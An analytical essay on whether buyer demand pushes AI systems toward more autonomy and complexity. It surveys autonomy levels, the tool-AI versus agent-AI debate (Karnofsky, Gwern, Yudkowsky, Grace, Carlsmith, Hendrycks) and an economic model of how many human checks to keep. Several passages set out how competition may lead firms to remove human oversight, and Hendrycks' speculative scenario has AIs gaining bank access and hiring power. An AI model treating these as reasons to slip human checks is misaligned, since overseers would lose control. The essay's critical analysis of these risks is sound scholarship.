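# Market demand as a driver of complexity and autonomy in AI systems

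## What demand, complexity and autonomy mean

Market demand, meaning what buyers are willing to pay for, is a common explanation for why AI systems now do more on their own and contain more parts. For example, a firm that bills its customers every month can buy a system that drafts each invoice for an employee to approve, or one that issues the invoice itself. Automatic issue saves staff time on each bill, but a wrong amount can reach the customer before anyone at the firm has seen it. If most firms prefer automatic issue and will pay extra for it, sellers have a reason to build systems that need people less. The example doesn't establish whether firms do prefer it, or whether such systems must also be more complex.

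Accounting software already offers both arrangements. In Xero, a firm can set a recurring transaction to "Save as Draft" or "Approve". ApprovalMax's *How are recurring Bills/Invoices handled?* explains that drafts wait until someone submits them for approval, while the "Approve" setting approves the transaction automatically and bypasses ApprovalMax's own approval steps. AI products also offer both. Intuit, which makes the accounting package QuickBooks, describes an assistant that drafts payment reminders, shows why it chose a particular tone, and lets the customer approve each reminder before it goes out. QuickBooks also advertises a connection to the AI model Claude that can create an invoice, generate a payment link, send the invoice and record it in the books. Intuit reports that businesses get paid five days faster on average when they send the AI-drafted reminders. This figure comes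 from the seller and includes no comparison with reminders sent without approval, but it concerns a product that lets a person decide whether to send each reminder.

### Demand, and the two explanations built on it

Demand here means willingness to pay, which is narrower than wanting. If a finance director says in a survey that full automation is the goal but then renews the subscription to a drafting tool, the demand is for drafting. Demand also differs from what suppliers offer. If a software company adds automatic sending to every subscription at no extra charge, heavy use shows that customers find the feature convenient, but not that any of them would have paid for it.

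Demand pull explains innovation as starting with buyers, who want something that firms then build to win their money. Supply push explains it as starting with builders, whose abilities, beliefs and funds determine what reaches the market. Buyers then decide what to do with it. The Open University's *5.4 Market (demand) pull* presents the two as near opposites. In the pull model it describes, customers supply the ideas and research departments only react. Lane (2023) separates the two less sharply in *P – Push Versus Pull*, arguing that either force can start an innovation but both must eventually combine for it to succeed.

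Lane's position makes the evidence harder to interpret. If sales of invoice-issuing systems double in a year, buyers may have been asking for them all along, or an AI developer may have trained a model that could do the job and then looked for customers. The sales figure is consistent with either explanation. Better evidence would come from cases where buyers could choose between a more and a less autonomous version at different prices, or from the order of events, such as whether customers' requests came before or after the product.

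### Complexity in the design, in the model and around the model

Complexity in an AI system can sit in several places, and it can rise in one of them while it falls in another.

The design complexity of an engineered system depends on how many parts it has and, above all, on how many other parts each one affects. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) uses the second of these as its measure. In an invoicing program with forty separate page templates, a programmer can edit one template without changing the others. A program with only six parts is harder to change if a new tax table alters the invoice, the ledger, the reminder and the payment link.

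Model complexity is a property of the trained model, which engineers do not assemble piece by piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's parameters as numbers that it acquires from data during training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Two measures of a model's size are its number of parameters and the number of calculations used to train it. Model complexity also includes opacity, or how hard it is for people to understand why a model produced a given output, but opacity has no comparable count.

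Model size is a less complete guide to complexity than it was. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computation when the model is used. Much of that extra computation goes into intermediate reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and developers usually charge by the token. A model can therefore cost more to run when it reasons at length about a disputed invoice than when it answers immediately, even though its parameters are the same.

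Then there is the software around the model. A scaffold is the ordinary code that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, puts the division into a formula, writing an agent at time *t* as a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Σ for the scaffold, and together they determine how the agent behaves. Sources differ on what "harness" means. *SIA* (2026) uses it as another word for scaffold, covering all the fixed code and fixed instructions in the agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, uses it only for the model's instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the computing environment as separate components. Two people counting the parts of the same product can therefore get different totals.

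A builder can also add more agents without changing the model. In a multi-agent system, several model instances divide the work and pass results to one another. One might read the contract, another calculate the amount due and a third check the draft. Each handover is a new connection that can fail, and each instance uses tokens to read what the others wrote. Scaffolds and teams of agents are strictly a case of design complexity, but they deserve separate attention because they are much easier to alter than a model. A programmer can rewrite a scaffold without retraining anything, whereas Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

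### Agents, tool AI and the five levels of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a narrower definition, reserving the term for systems that plan and act "with little to no human oversight". The broader definition works better for studying demand. Under the narrower one, growth in sales of agents would count as growth in sales of autonomy by definition, without any evidence of how buyers use them.

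Tool AI, by contrast, only gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. Karnofsky proposed such systems as a safer path than agents, and people have disputed ever since whether they can compete with agents in the market. The term can be confusing because agents also use tools.

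Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have long ranked machines by it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment; the levels of driving automation that carmakers use are a later example. For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role toward its user, and the role left to the user. The last is the most useful here, because a firm that pays for automatic invoicing is paying to change what its employees have to do.

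Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built their scale on that basis. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name their five levels after the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, they describe the same agent at each level. The model, tools, computer and request do not change. In every case, the user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

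| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes reports and completes code as the user works | Plans and directs the whole project |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarizes reports while the user analyzes the data | Edits the plan and takes over any of the agent's work |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the project, asking the user for preferences and expert advice | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no means of taking over |
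| L4 | Approver | Chooses the sources, the data and the report format, and stops only for obstacles such as a missing password or for a sign-off | Names in advance the actions that need approval, then accepts or rejects them |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the finished report and finds its own way around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The line between L3 and L4 is the least obvious. Before writing a report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, whereas an L4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation.

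On this scale, the invoice-drafting system's level depends on how much it does unprompted. If it writes a line of text when a clerk asks for one, it is at L1. If it prepares the monthly run unprompted and needs only a signature, it is at L4, one level below a system that issues the bills with no way for anyone to intervene. An approval button is therefore weak evidence of low autonomy. It is weaker still if the clerk clicks it without reading, which Feng and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of L4.

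Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every step, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. If more capable models do not automatically become more autonomous, then someone chooses how autonomous they are, and buyers may influence that choice.

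Autonomy is less clearly separate from capability in the measurement Feng and colleagues propose. They would run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement round by round until its score passes a threshold. The involvement needed at that point determines its autonomy level. An agent can need help because its designers told it to ask or because it is not good enough to finish alone, and it gets the same level either way. Capability also limits the level a developer can sensibly choose, because few customers would pay for a system that issues invoices unattended but does it badly.

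Anthropic adds a different qualification, describing autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" that the model, the user and the product shape together. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off, so the same software can operate at different levels in two offices. Commercial products often span several levels even before users change any settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 agents and found that one chat product could offer ordinary conversation at L1 and a "deep research" mode at L3 to L5. The ratings are based on public documentation, not tests of the agents' behavior, so they describe what the products allow rather than what customers do with them.

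Feng and colleagues also count another AI agent as a possible "user". In a multi-agent system, an agent could therefore consult its user constantly with no person involved. Human involvement is the kind that matters for questions about what firms buy.

### Autonomy without complexity, and complexity without autonomy

A simple system can be autonomous. A basic thermostat is little more than a temperature sensor and a switch, yet it turns the heating on and off without anyone's approval. Xero's "Approve" setting for invoices is similar, a plain rule that lets recurring bills through without a human decision. A large language model that only answers questions may have hundreds of billions of parameters that nobody fully understands. Despite this complexity, it is hardly autonomous in the sense that concerns users' roles, because it leaves every action to the person who reads the answer.

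Complexity and autonomy sometimes move in opposite directions. Keeping a person involved takes additional software. Intuit's reminder assistant needs a display of relevant excerpts and past history for the customer to judge, which a system that sent the reminder itself could omit. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a study of agents that select training data for other models, reports a similar trade-off. An agent with a weak scaffold produced only plans, while the same model with a strong scaffold produced valid procedures for choosing data. The stronger scaffold improved performance but reduced autonomy, because it prescribed more of the method. Autonomy in that study means freedom to decide how to do the work, which differs from freedom from supervision, since a fully scripted process can run unsupervised without choosing any of its method.

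Evidence that buyers pay for autonomy therefore does not show that they pay for complexity, and a product can become more complex without reducing its users' work. There are four views on how demand affects the two. According to the demand-pull view, buyers reward systems that do more on their own, and competition drives designers toward greater autonomy and complexity together. According to the cost view, complex systems are expensive to build, check and repair, so buyers often refuse them and simple designs frequently win. A third view is that complexity moves from the parts engineers design by hand into the trained model. The supply-push view attributes the trend toward autonomy and complexity mainly to the abilities, beliefs and money of the companies that build AI, and less to what buyers want.

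## The argument that competition favours autonomous systems

Much of the case for demand pull comes from a dispute about safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky assessed the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. He objected, among other things, that it assumed such an AI would be an agent. He thought the AI could stay in "tool mode" instead. His critics answered that people would choose agents over tools because agents are faster, cheaper and more useful.

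### Karnofsky's tool mode

Karnofsky argued that a tool such as Google Maps differs from an agent only in the last step of its program. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action with its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually write the calculation separately from the execution and leave the execution out. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could run this way, and that a very capable AI would still be extremely useful as a tool.

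Some people had already told Karnofsky that developers would choose agents in order to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He answered that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not try to show that developers would choose otherwise. His proposal also allowed for more autonomy over time, since programmers could let a tool skip particular steps of human review when it collected data, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

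Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, disputed the idea that software naturally makes suggestions. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without asking the user. Factory robots and trading programs also act without asking. People notice the software that consults them because it is visible to them. In most other cases, Yudkowsky argued, human advice costs too much or adds too little.

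His examples are mostly small, frequent decisions that engineers understand well. They are weaker evidence about decisions such as how much to bill a customer, where mistakes are more expensive and a person may have information that the software lacks. Still, they shift the question from what software can do to the economic one of what human involvement is worth.

### The cost of waiting for a person

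The writer Gwern Branwen developed the economic side of the reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2018). Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows without limit, *p/s* shrinks toward zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*). Here the AI is the part that gets faster, and 1 − *p* is the share of the time that a person takes. Even an instantaneous AI can only double the speed if the person accounts for half of the time, or increase it tenfold if the person accounts for a tenth.

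The formula also shows why the pressure might grow over time. Suppose an AI takes nine seconds to prepare a decision and a person takes one second to approve it.

| Speed of the AI | AI's time | Person's time | Total | Speed-up from then removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 9 s | 1 s | 10 s | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 0.9 s | 1 s | 1.9 s | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.09 s | 1 s | 1.09 s | 12 times |

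At first, a firm gains little by removing a person who takes one second to approve an AI's work. Once the AI is a hundred times faster, that second makes up more than nine-tenths of the total time. Gwern concludes that replacing the person may eventually be worthwhile even if the replacement is worse in many other respects.

The essay's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of a firm's delay, the firm can at most double its trading speed while keeping the overseer, a limit that a rival without one doesn't face. Gwern uses this to explain the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital. No firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when the software went wrong, it was hard for anyone to find the fault and step in before the losses mounted. The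 case supports the claim that competition can lead firms to remove human approval, and it shows that doing so can lead to losses. It doesn't show that competition favours complexity, since a simple trading rule gains as much from acting at once as an elaborate one does.

However, trading is an extreme case. Amdahl's law limits how quickly a firm can finish one decision, but the firm can still finish more decisions in a day by adding reviewers. Ten reviewers working in parallel can approve ten times as many invoices as one, although each invoice takes as long as before. The same formula applies to cost. If reviewers' wages make up half the cost of billing, automating everything else for free can at most halve that cost. A firm therefore has some reason to remove reviewers wherever wages matter, even if the work can wait a few hours, as a monthly invoice usually can. The pressure is strongest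 where a short delay loses the sale.

Gwern makes a similar argument about human error. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among moves the program suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. At that point, human involvement did more harm than good. Gwern suggests that airline pilots who oversee autopilots may be approaching the same point. Airlines still employ pilots, though, despite doubts about their contribution to safety.

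### Whether an agent can always match a tool

A separate argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* does not depend on speed. An agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can decline to act and simply give advice. When actions are no help, it does as well as the tool, and when they do help, it can do better. If *T* is the set of ways in which a tool can behave and *A* is the larger set open to an agent, and *V* is the value of the result, then

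max V over A ≥ max V over T

Gwern limits this claim to agents that have enough data to learn when not to act and are used for long enough to make up for the losses from experimenting.

A buyer has to add a third condition, because the ability to act can be costly even when the agent does not use it. Suppose that a firm gives an invoicing agent access to its bank account but uses it only to write drafts. The drafts may be as good as a drafting tool's. The firm must nevertheless guard against a mistaken payment, have someone read the activity log, and perhaps pay more for insurance. If *C* is the extra cost of errors, checking and liability, the agent is the better purchase only when

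(max V over A) − (max V over T) > C

Gwern's proof shows that the left side is not negative, but not that it exceeds *C*, so unless *C* is zero, it does not show that an agent is always at least as good a purchase. Buyers can avoid part of the cost by not checking, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect competition to push firms to skip checks when checking is hard.

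Gwern also claims that agents will give better answers than tools, because a system that can choose what to study learns faster. In a toy problem from active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label, the program must find the point on a scale where the right answer changes from no to yes. With random examples, the number it needs to get within an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range every time, so the number grows only as log(1/ε). For an error of 1%, it needs roughly 100 random examples or about seven chosen ones. In a larger case, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, and it became superhuman only after it had played against itself.

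A system can act in these ways without authority over a customer's affairs. AlphaGo tried out its moves on a simulated board, and a program that chooses its own training examples can still become a product that only answers questions. Gwern counts YouTube as a case of an agent replacing a tool, because the company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learns from rewards, but the newer system still recommended videos. Feng and colleagues define levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, so such a change need not raise autonomy on their scale.

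Competition could easily make AI systems more complex. Gwern describes systems that choose their own data, their own design and how much computation to spend on each problem, and accepts that these are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. Gwern expects their better performance to justify the extra difficulty and computation, especially on difficult and valuable tasks. This gives buyers a reason to pay for complexity, but they would be paying for better answers, which they might want from a tool as much as from an agent.

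### Military buyers, cheap copies and selection

Armies may value speed even more than traders do. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), a post based partly on that paper, he called the military pressure the strongest. A missile defense system such as Israel's Iron Dome has so little time to respond that a delay can lead to deaths. His slides, *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), quote a 2011 Defense Department report on unmanned ground vehicles, which gave "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. The report is good evidence of what a buyer with a very large budget said it wanted, but not of what the department later bought.

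Omohundro also pointed to the cost of copying. If each copy of a system needs an hour of human attention a day, a thousand copies need about 125 people working eight-hour days. Copies that need no attention cost little more than the computers they run on. A seller running many copies can therefore charge much less for the autonomous version, and customers may choose it for its price without caring how autonomous it is.

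In 2013 Omohundro expected people to deploy very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so". He based this forecast on the pressure to build such systems combined with the growth of computing power, so even if it was correct, it would not show how much of the change came from buyers and how much from better technology.

A more general version of the argument compares the market with evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a story, which he labels speculative, in which companies at first check an AI's work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, they remove the checks to save effort. They then give the AI vaguer tasks, such as devising a whole marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist giving AIs this autonomy lose out to their competitors.

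Hendrycks argues that natural selection will operate on AI systems if they meet three conditions. The systems must differ from one another, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI products plausibly meet all three. But these conditions only establish that selection happens, and leave open whether it favors autonomy. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis of his argument, makes the gap easier to see. In its standard form it is

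Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is a product's level of autonomy, *w* is the factor by which its use grows in a year, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive only if the more autonomous products spread faster. The second term covers changes developers make to each product between versions.

Suppose an L2 product and an L4 product each have 100 customers, so the average level is 3 (treating the levels as numbers, which is a simplification). If they have 150 and 250 customers a year later, the average rises to 3.25, entirely through the first term. If both instead grow to 200 customers and each developer makes its product a quarter of a level more autonomous, the average also rises to 3.25, but entirely through the second term. The L4 product's share of customers grows only in the first case, and those customers may have chosen it because its model was better. In the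 second case, the developers could have acted on customers' requests or on their own beliefs about what would sell.

Hendrycks lists simplicity, along with accuracy and efficiency, among the properties that affect how widely people adopt an AI system. Selection could therefore favor simple designs over elaborate ones even while it favors autonomy.

Later writers disagree about how much choice remains. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the shift to goal-pursuing systems to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter on the economics of such systems, treats the kinds of agents people end up with as a design choice that institutions can influence. Hendrycks is closer to the second position than his title suggests, because he thinks unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

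### What buyers want when they buy planning

Joseph Carlsmith treated the incentives more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he asked whether people would have strong incentives to build AI systems that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, including how power works in it. He placed the most weight on usefulness. Creating and selling a product, running an experiment or winning an election all require someone to predict the results of different actions and choose among them. Trial and error often takes too much time or too many resources, so a system that cannot plan would be of limited help.

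Carlsmith also gave reasons for doubt. Translation and protein classification do not seem to need this kind of planning. Specialized systems may need less of it than general ones, and its dangers may deter developers. He was wary of assuming that an AI must plan to do a task because people do, since such predictions have a poor record. He wrote that he would find it a substantial source of comfort if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

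Carlsmith uses the word "incentive" to cover more than demand. In his example, people will pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them. He would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. Likewise, customers might want only a reliable assistant, while the cheapest way to train one produces a system that plans. He also thinks planning could be an unintended byproduct of training. In either case, the market would fill with planning systems that nobody had asked for, and anyone looking only at sales figures would think buyers had wanted them.

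Planning and autonomy can also exist separately. Carlsmith counts a system that only answers questions as a possible planner, because it might plan how to gather and process information. A company could also automate the strategic work of its chief executive with several systems, none of which plans by itself. One might propose plans, another predict their effect on earnings, a third judge whether they were legal and ethical, and a fourth divide them into tasks. People could do some of these jobs, but Carlsmith expects that efficiency would push toward fuller automation as the machines got faster, for much the same reason as Gwern. The multi-system design would have more parts than a single planner and leave more places for a person to intervene.

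Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the book's online supplement, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense, users want them and investors are excited. It cites a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and announcements of agents by Microsoft, Google and xAI. This evidence all comes from sellers. It shows that large companies expected agents to be worth building, which is some evidence of demand, since such companies study their customers, but it is equally good evidence of supply push. The supplement also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its engineers intend. If so, agents would have appeared even without demand for autonomy.

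### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that economic pressure exists but doubts that it proves much. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she distinguishes degrees of goal-directedness, ranging from a thermostat to a utility maximizer, an idealized system that always does whatever best serves a single measure of success. A utility maximizer set to keep a room at 68 degrees might upgrade the house, fund research into heating and eventually build a mining empire. What Grace calls weak pseudo-agents fall between these extremes. They reliably bring about a result in familiar conditions without searching for strange new ways to do so. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules.

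Grace sees economic incentives both for and against goal-directedness. A goal-directed system saves its owner the work of deciding what to do next, so people will pay for some goal-directedness. But a system that pursues its goal too thoroughly will do things its owner did not want, and the owner will pay less for it. The most profitable level would therefore be in between. As minor, anecdotal evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She also expects the market to produce more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the owner.

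She also argues that any pressure toward goal-directed systems has finite strength, so knowing its direction does not tell us how far it will move the market in a given time. *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, an AI Impacts page that Grace last edited in 2024, describes AI systems with preferences of their own as likely to be "commercially desirable" in many cases, compared with tools, but does not estimate how desirable.

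*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts that people may build pseudo-agents first, but expects superintelligent systems to modify themselves until they behave like consistent maximizers. It concedes that concerns about trust and reliability may push toward less agency if progress is slow and many pseudo-agents build one another's successors. This argument is about what AI systems might do to themselves, so it does little to rebut Grace's claim about what people will pay for.

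Another reply depends on how hard the task is. A rule-following robot can tidy a house because houses are much alike. But a company that wants a cure for a disease nobody has managed to treat needs a system that can find a new method, because the familiar ones have already failed. Carlsmith similarly argues that planning matters most in complex, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. Buyers with such problems would pay for more goal-directedness than buyers of household robots, so the reply is strong for research and strategy and weak for routine work, which includes most invoicing.

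Grace also described what the world might look like if she were right. In one scenario, demand is mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, like the text generator GPT or the image generator DALL-E, and agents remain a small part of the economy. This is less plausible than it was in 2022, because companies have since developed and advertised agents widely, although advertising is not a measure of agents' share of the economy. In another scenario, AI systems make strategic plans and pursue goals such as Walmart's profits, but stay within the role their designers gave them. These systems could still be highly autonomous. The rule-following robot needs nobody's approval and would rank near the top of a scale based on the user's role, yet it has almost none of the goal-directedness that worries Grace. If her objection is correct, it would limit how single-mindedly AI systems pursue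 their goals, but buyers could still demand less and less human involvement.

### What the argument predicts

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". With that qualification, the claim is consistent with any outcome, including one in which nobody buys an agent. It would be testable only if it included predictions about where autonomy will spread, how fast, and who will pay for it.

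If human approval is a disadvantage mainly because it takes time, it should disappear first where delay is expensive and people can measure results quickly, as in trading, and later where errors can go unnoticed for months. Approval should also become rarer as AI gets faster, even among the same customers doing the same work. Customers choosing between two versions of a product with the same underlying model should pay more for the one that needs less of their time. Companies that insist on human approval should lose business to rivals that drop it, unless the law requires both to keep it.

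The argument would be weaker if customers kept approval switched on long after the AI had become reliable enough to work without it, or refused to pay extra for the more autonomous version. If they gave up approval only where mistakes are easy to reverse, that would suggest that the consequences of errors matter more to them than speed. If autonomy rose mainly when developers released better models or changed the default settings, without customers asking for the change, supply push would be the better explanation. Eric Drexler, a critic of the agent-centered picture, directly contradicted the argument in 2019 when he predicted that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

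The case for complexity has to be tested separately from the case for autonomy. If Gwern's claim about learning is right, elaborate systems should outperform simple ones by enough to justify their cost, especially on hard problems. The claim about delay does not imply this, because a simple rule like Xero's removes the human delay as completely as a team of AI agents would.

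## An economic model of how much work to leave unchecked

Most work has several points at which a person could check what an AI has done, and a firm can keep some of these checks and remove the rest. Gwern's argument about delay treats human approval as something a firm either keeps or drops, whereas *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models the choice of which checks to keep. The model minimizes the human time needed by dividing the work between people and AI. A firm would pay up to the value of the time saved, so the model also suggests when there would be demand for autonomy.

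### Steps, checks and chains

In the model, a firm must complete every step in a fixed sequence. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, the AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an automated step, the AI does the work and passes the result to the next step without anyone checking it.

Demirer and colleagues use the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining a business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist defines the question and presents the findings by hand. The AI does the three steps in between, and the data scientist checks only the report. Fetching the data and building the analysis are therefore automated, while drafting the report is augmented. These three steps form a chain, a run of consecutive AI steps with a human check only at the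 end.

Every chain in the model ends with a check, so an AI step on its own is always augmented, and a step can be automated only inside a longer chain. This is close to L4 of the five levels of autonomy, where the user approves the agent's work. The model has no equivalent of L5, where nobody approves anything, so it can explain why firms would check less often but not why they would stop checking.

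The cost of a chain depends on two quantities. One is *t*, the time a person needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt at a step. The other is *q*, the probability that the attempt succeeds. When an attempt fails, the person notices and has the AI try again. An AI that succeeds with probability *q* needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so an augmented step takes *t*/*q* of human time. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does. If it runs from step ℓ to step *r*, it takes

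t_r / (q_ℓ × … × q_r)

The numerator includes only the time spent checking the last step. Adding a step to the front of the chain leaves that time unchanged but multiplies the denominator by another number below one, so the chain fails more often. The firm avoids a check, or some manual work, but has more failed attempts.

To find the cheapest arrangement, the firm can work forward through the sequence. Let *C*(*k*) be the least human time in which it can complete the first *k* steps, and *m_k* the time a person takes to do step *k* by hand. Then

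C(k) = min { C(k−1) + m_k , min over ℓ < k of [ C(ℓ) + t_k / (q_(ℓ+1) × … × q_k) ] }

Either a person does step *k*, or step *k* ends a chain that began earlier. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the size of this calculation grows only with the square of that number.

### Why a step's neighbors matter

Standard economic reasoning gives each step to whoever does it more cheaply. Demirer and colleagues show that this can be a mistake, using three consecutive steps with the following costs in units of time:

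| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Cheaper in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | Person (25 against 26.3) |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | Person (6 against 11.7) |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI (4.4 against 8) |

If the person does A and B and the AI does C, the total is 35.4 units. If the AI does all three and the person checks only the result of C, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The chain fails about three times in four, but each failure takes only four units to discover.

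The firm gives step B to the AI, even though a person does it in about half the time, because B lies between two steps that are worth handing over. Most of the saving comes from step A, which is slow to do and slow to check, but the AI nearly always gets it right. Without A, the firm would leave B to the person, because chaining B and C takes 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 for handling them separately.

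The example makes the strong assumption that a four-unit check of step C's result will reveal any mistake in step A, even though checking A by itself takes 25 units. Demirer and colleagues note that a firm would still gain from chaining if each extra step added a small enough amount of checking time. In this case, the chain would lose its advantage over the 35.4-unit arrangement if the final check took more than about nine units.

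The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the lowest possible total is 28 units, with no AI used. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both and the total falls to 24.2. In a February 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's research, slides and examples all come before the class, so an AI could prepare them in one run. A tutor does similar things between questions to the student, so there are few consecutive steps for an AI to chain together.

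That version also has an example in which a firm uses AI even though it is slower. Wages are proportional to skill, and a step that takes five hours by hand needs a worker with a skill level of 5, so it costs 25. The AI succeeds only one time in eight, and each check takes an hour, but the checker needs a skill level of only 1. With AI, the step takes eight hours on average and costs 8. Such a firm would be using AI to employ cheaper labor, and would have little reason to care how fast the AI was. The example works only if someone who could not do the step can still tell whether the AI has done it properly.

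### A worked example with five checks or one

The trade-off is easier to see when all the steps are alike. In a hypothetical example, an AI does a job with five steps and succeeds at each with probability *p*. A check takes a person five minutes, and the AI's own time is not counted. Checking every step takes an average of 5/*p* minutes per step, or 25/*p* in total, while checking only the finished job takes an average of 5/*p*⁵ minutes.

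| AI's success rate per step | Minutes if a person checks every step | Minutes if a person checks once | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26.3 | 6.5 | 1 check, 6.5 minutes |
| 80% | 31.3 | 15.3 | 1 check, 15.3 minutes |
| 70% | 35.7 | 29.7 | 2 checks, 24.8 minutes |
| 60% | 41.7 | 64.3 | 3 checks, 36.1 minutes |
| 40% | 62.5 | 488 | 5 checks, 62.5 minutes |

At a success rate of 95%, checking once at the end instead of after every step saves about 20 minutes per job. If the checker earns $60 an hour, the firm would pay up to $20 more per job for a product that runs to the end by itself than for one that stops after every step. At a success rate of 60%, it would pay more for the product that stops.

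For a five-step job, checking once and checking every step take equally long when *p*⁴ = 1/5, or a success rate of about 67% per step. For a job of *n* steps, the condition is *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/*n*. With twenty steps, the break-even rate rises to about 85%, so an AI that is good enough to do a short job unchecked may not be good enough to do a long one unchecked.

Some of the model's simplifications favor the long chain. Demirer and colleagues treat the AI's work as free, as it would be for a customer on a flat subscription. A customer who pays by the token would pay for every failed attempt. At a 60% success rate per step, the AI needs about 13 attempts to get all five steps right, so it runs about 64 steps, compared with about eight when a person checks each one. The model also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. An AI that has misunderstood a database column may misunderstand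 it every time, in which case retrying won't help.

The most important simplification is that the person catches every mistake. Suppose instead that the AI succeeds at 95% of steps, a check on a single step misses 5% of failures, and a check on the finished job misses 30%. The final check might be worse because it is hard to tell from a well-written report that the AI fetched the wrong customers' data three steps earlier.

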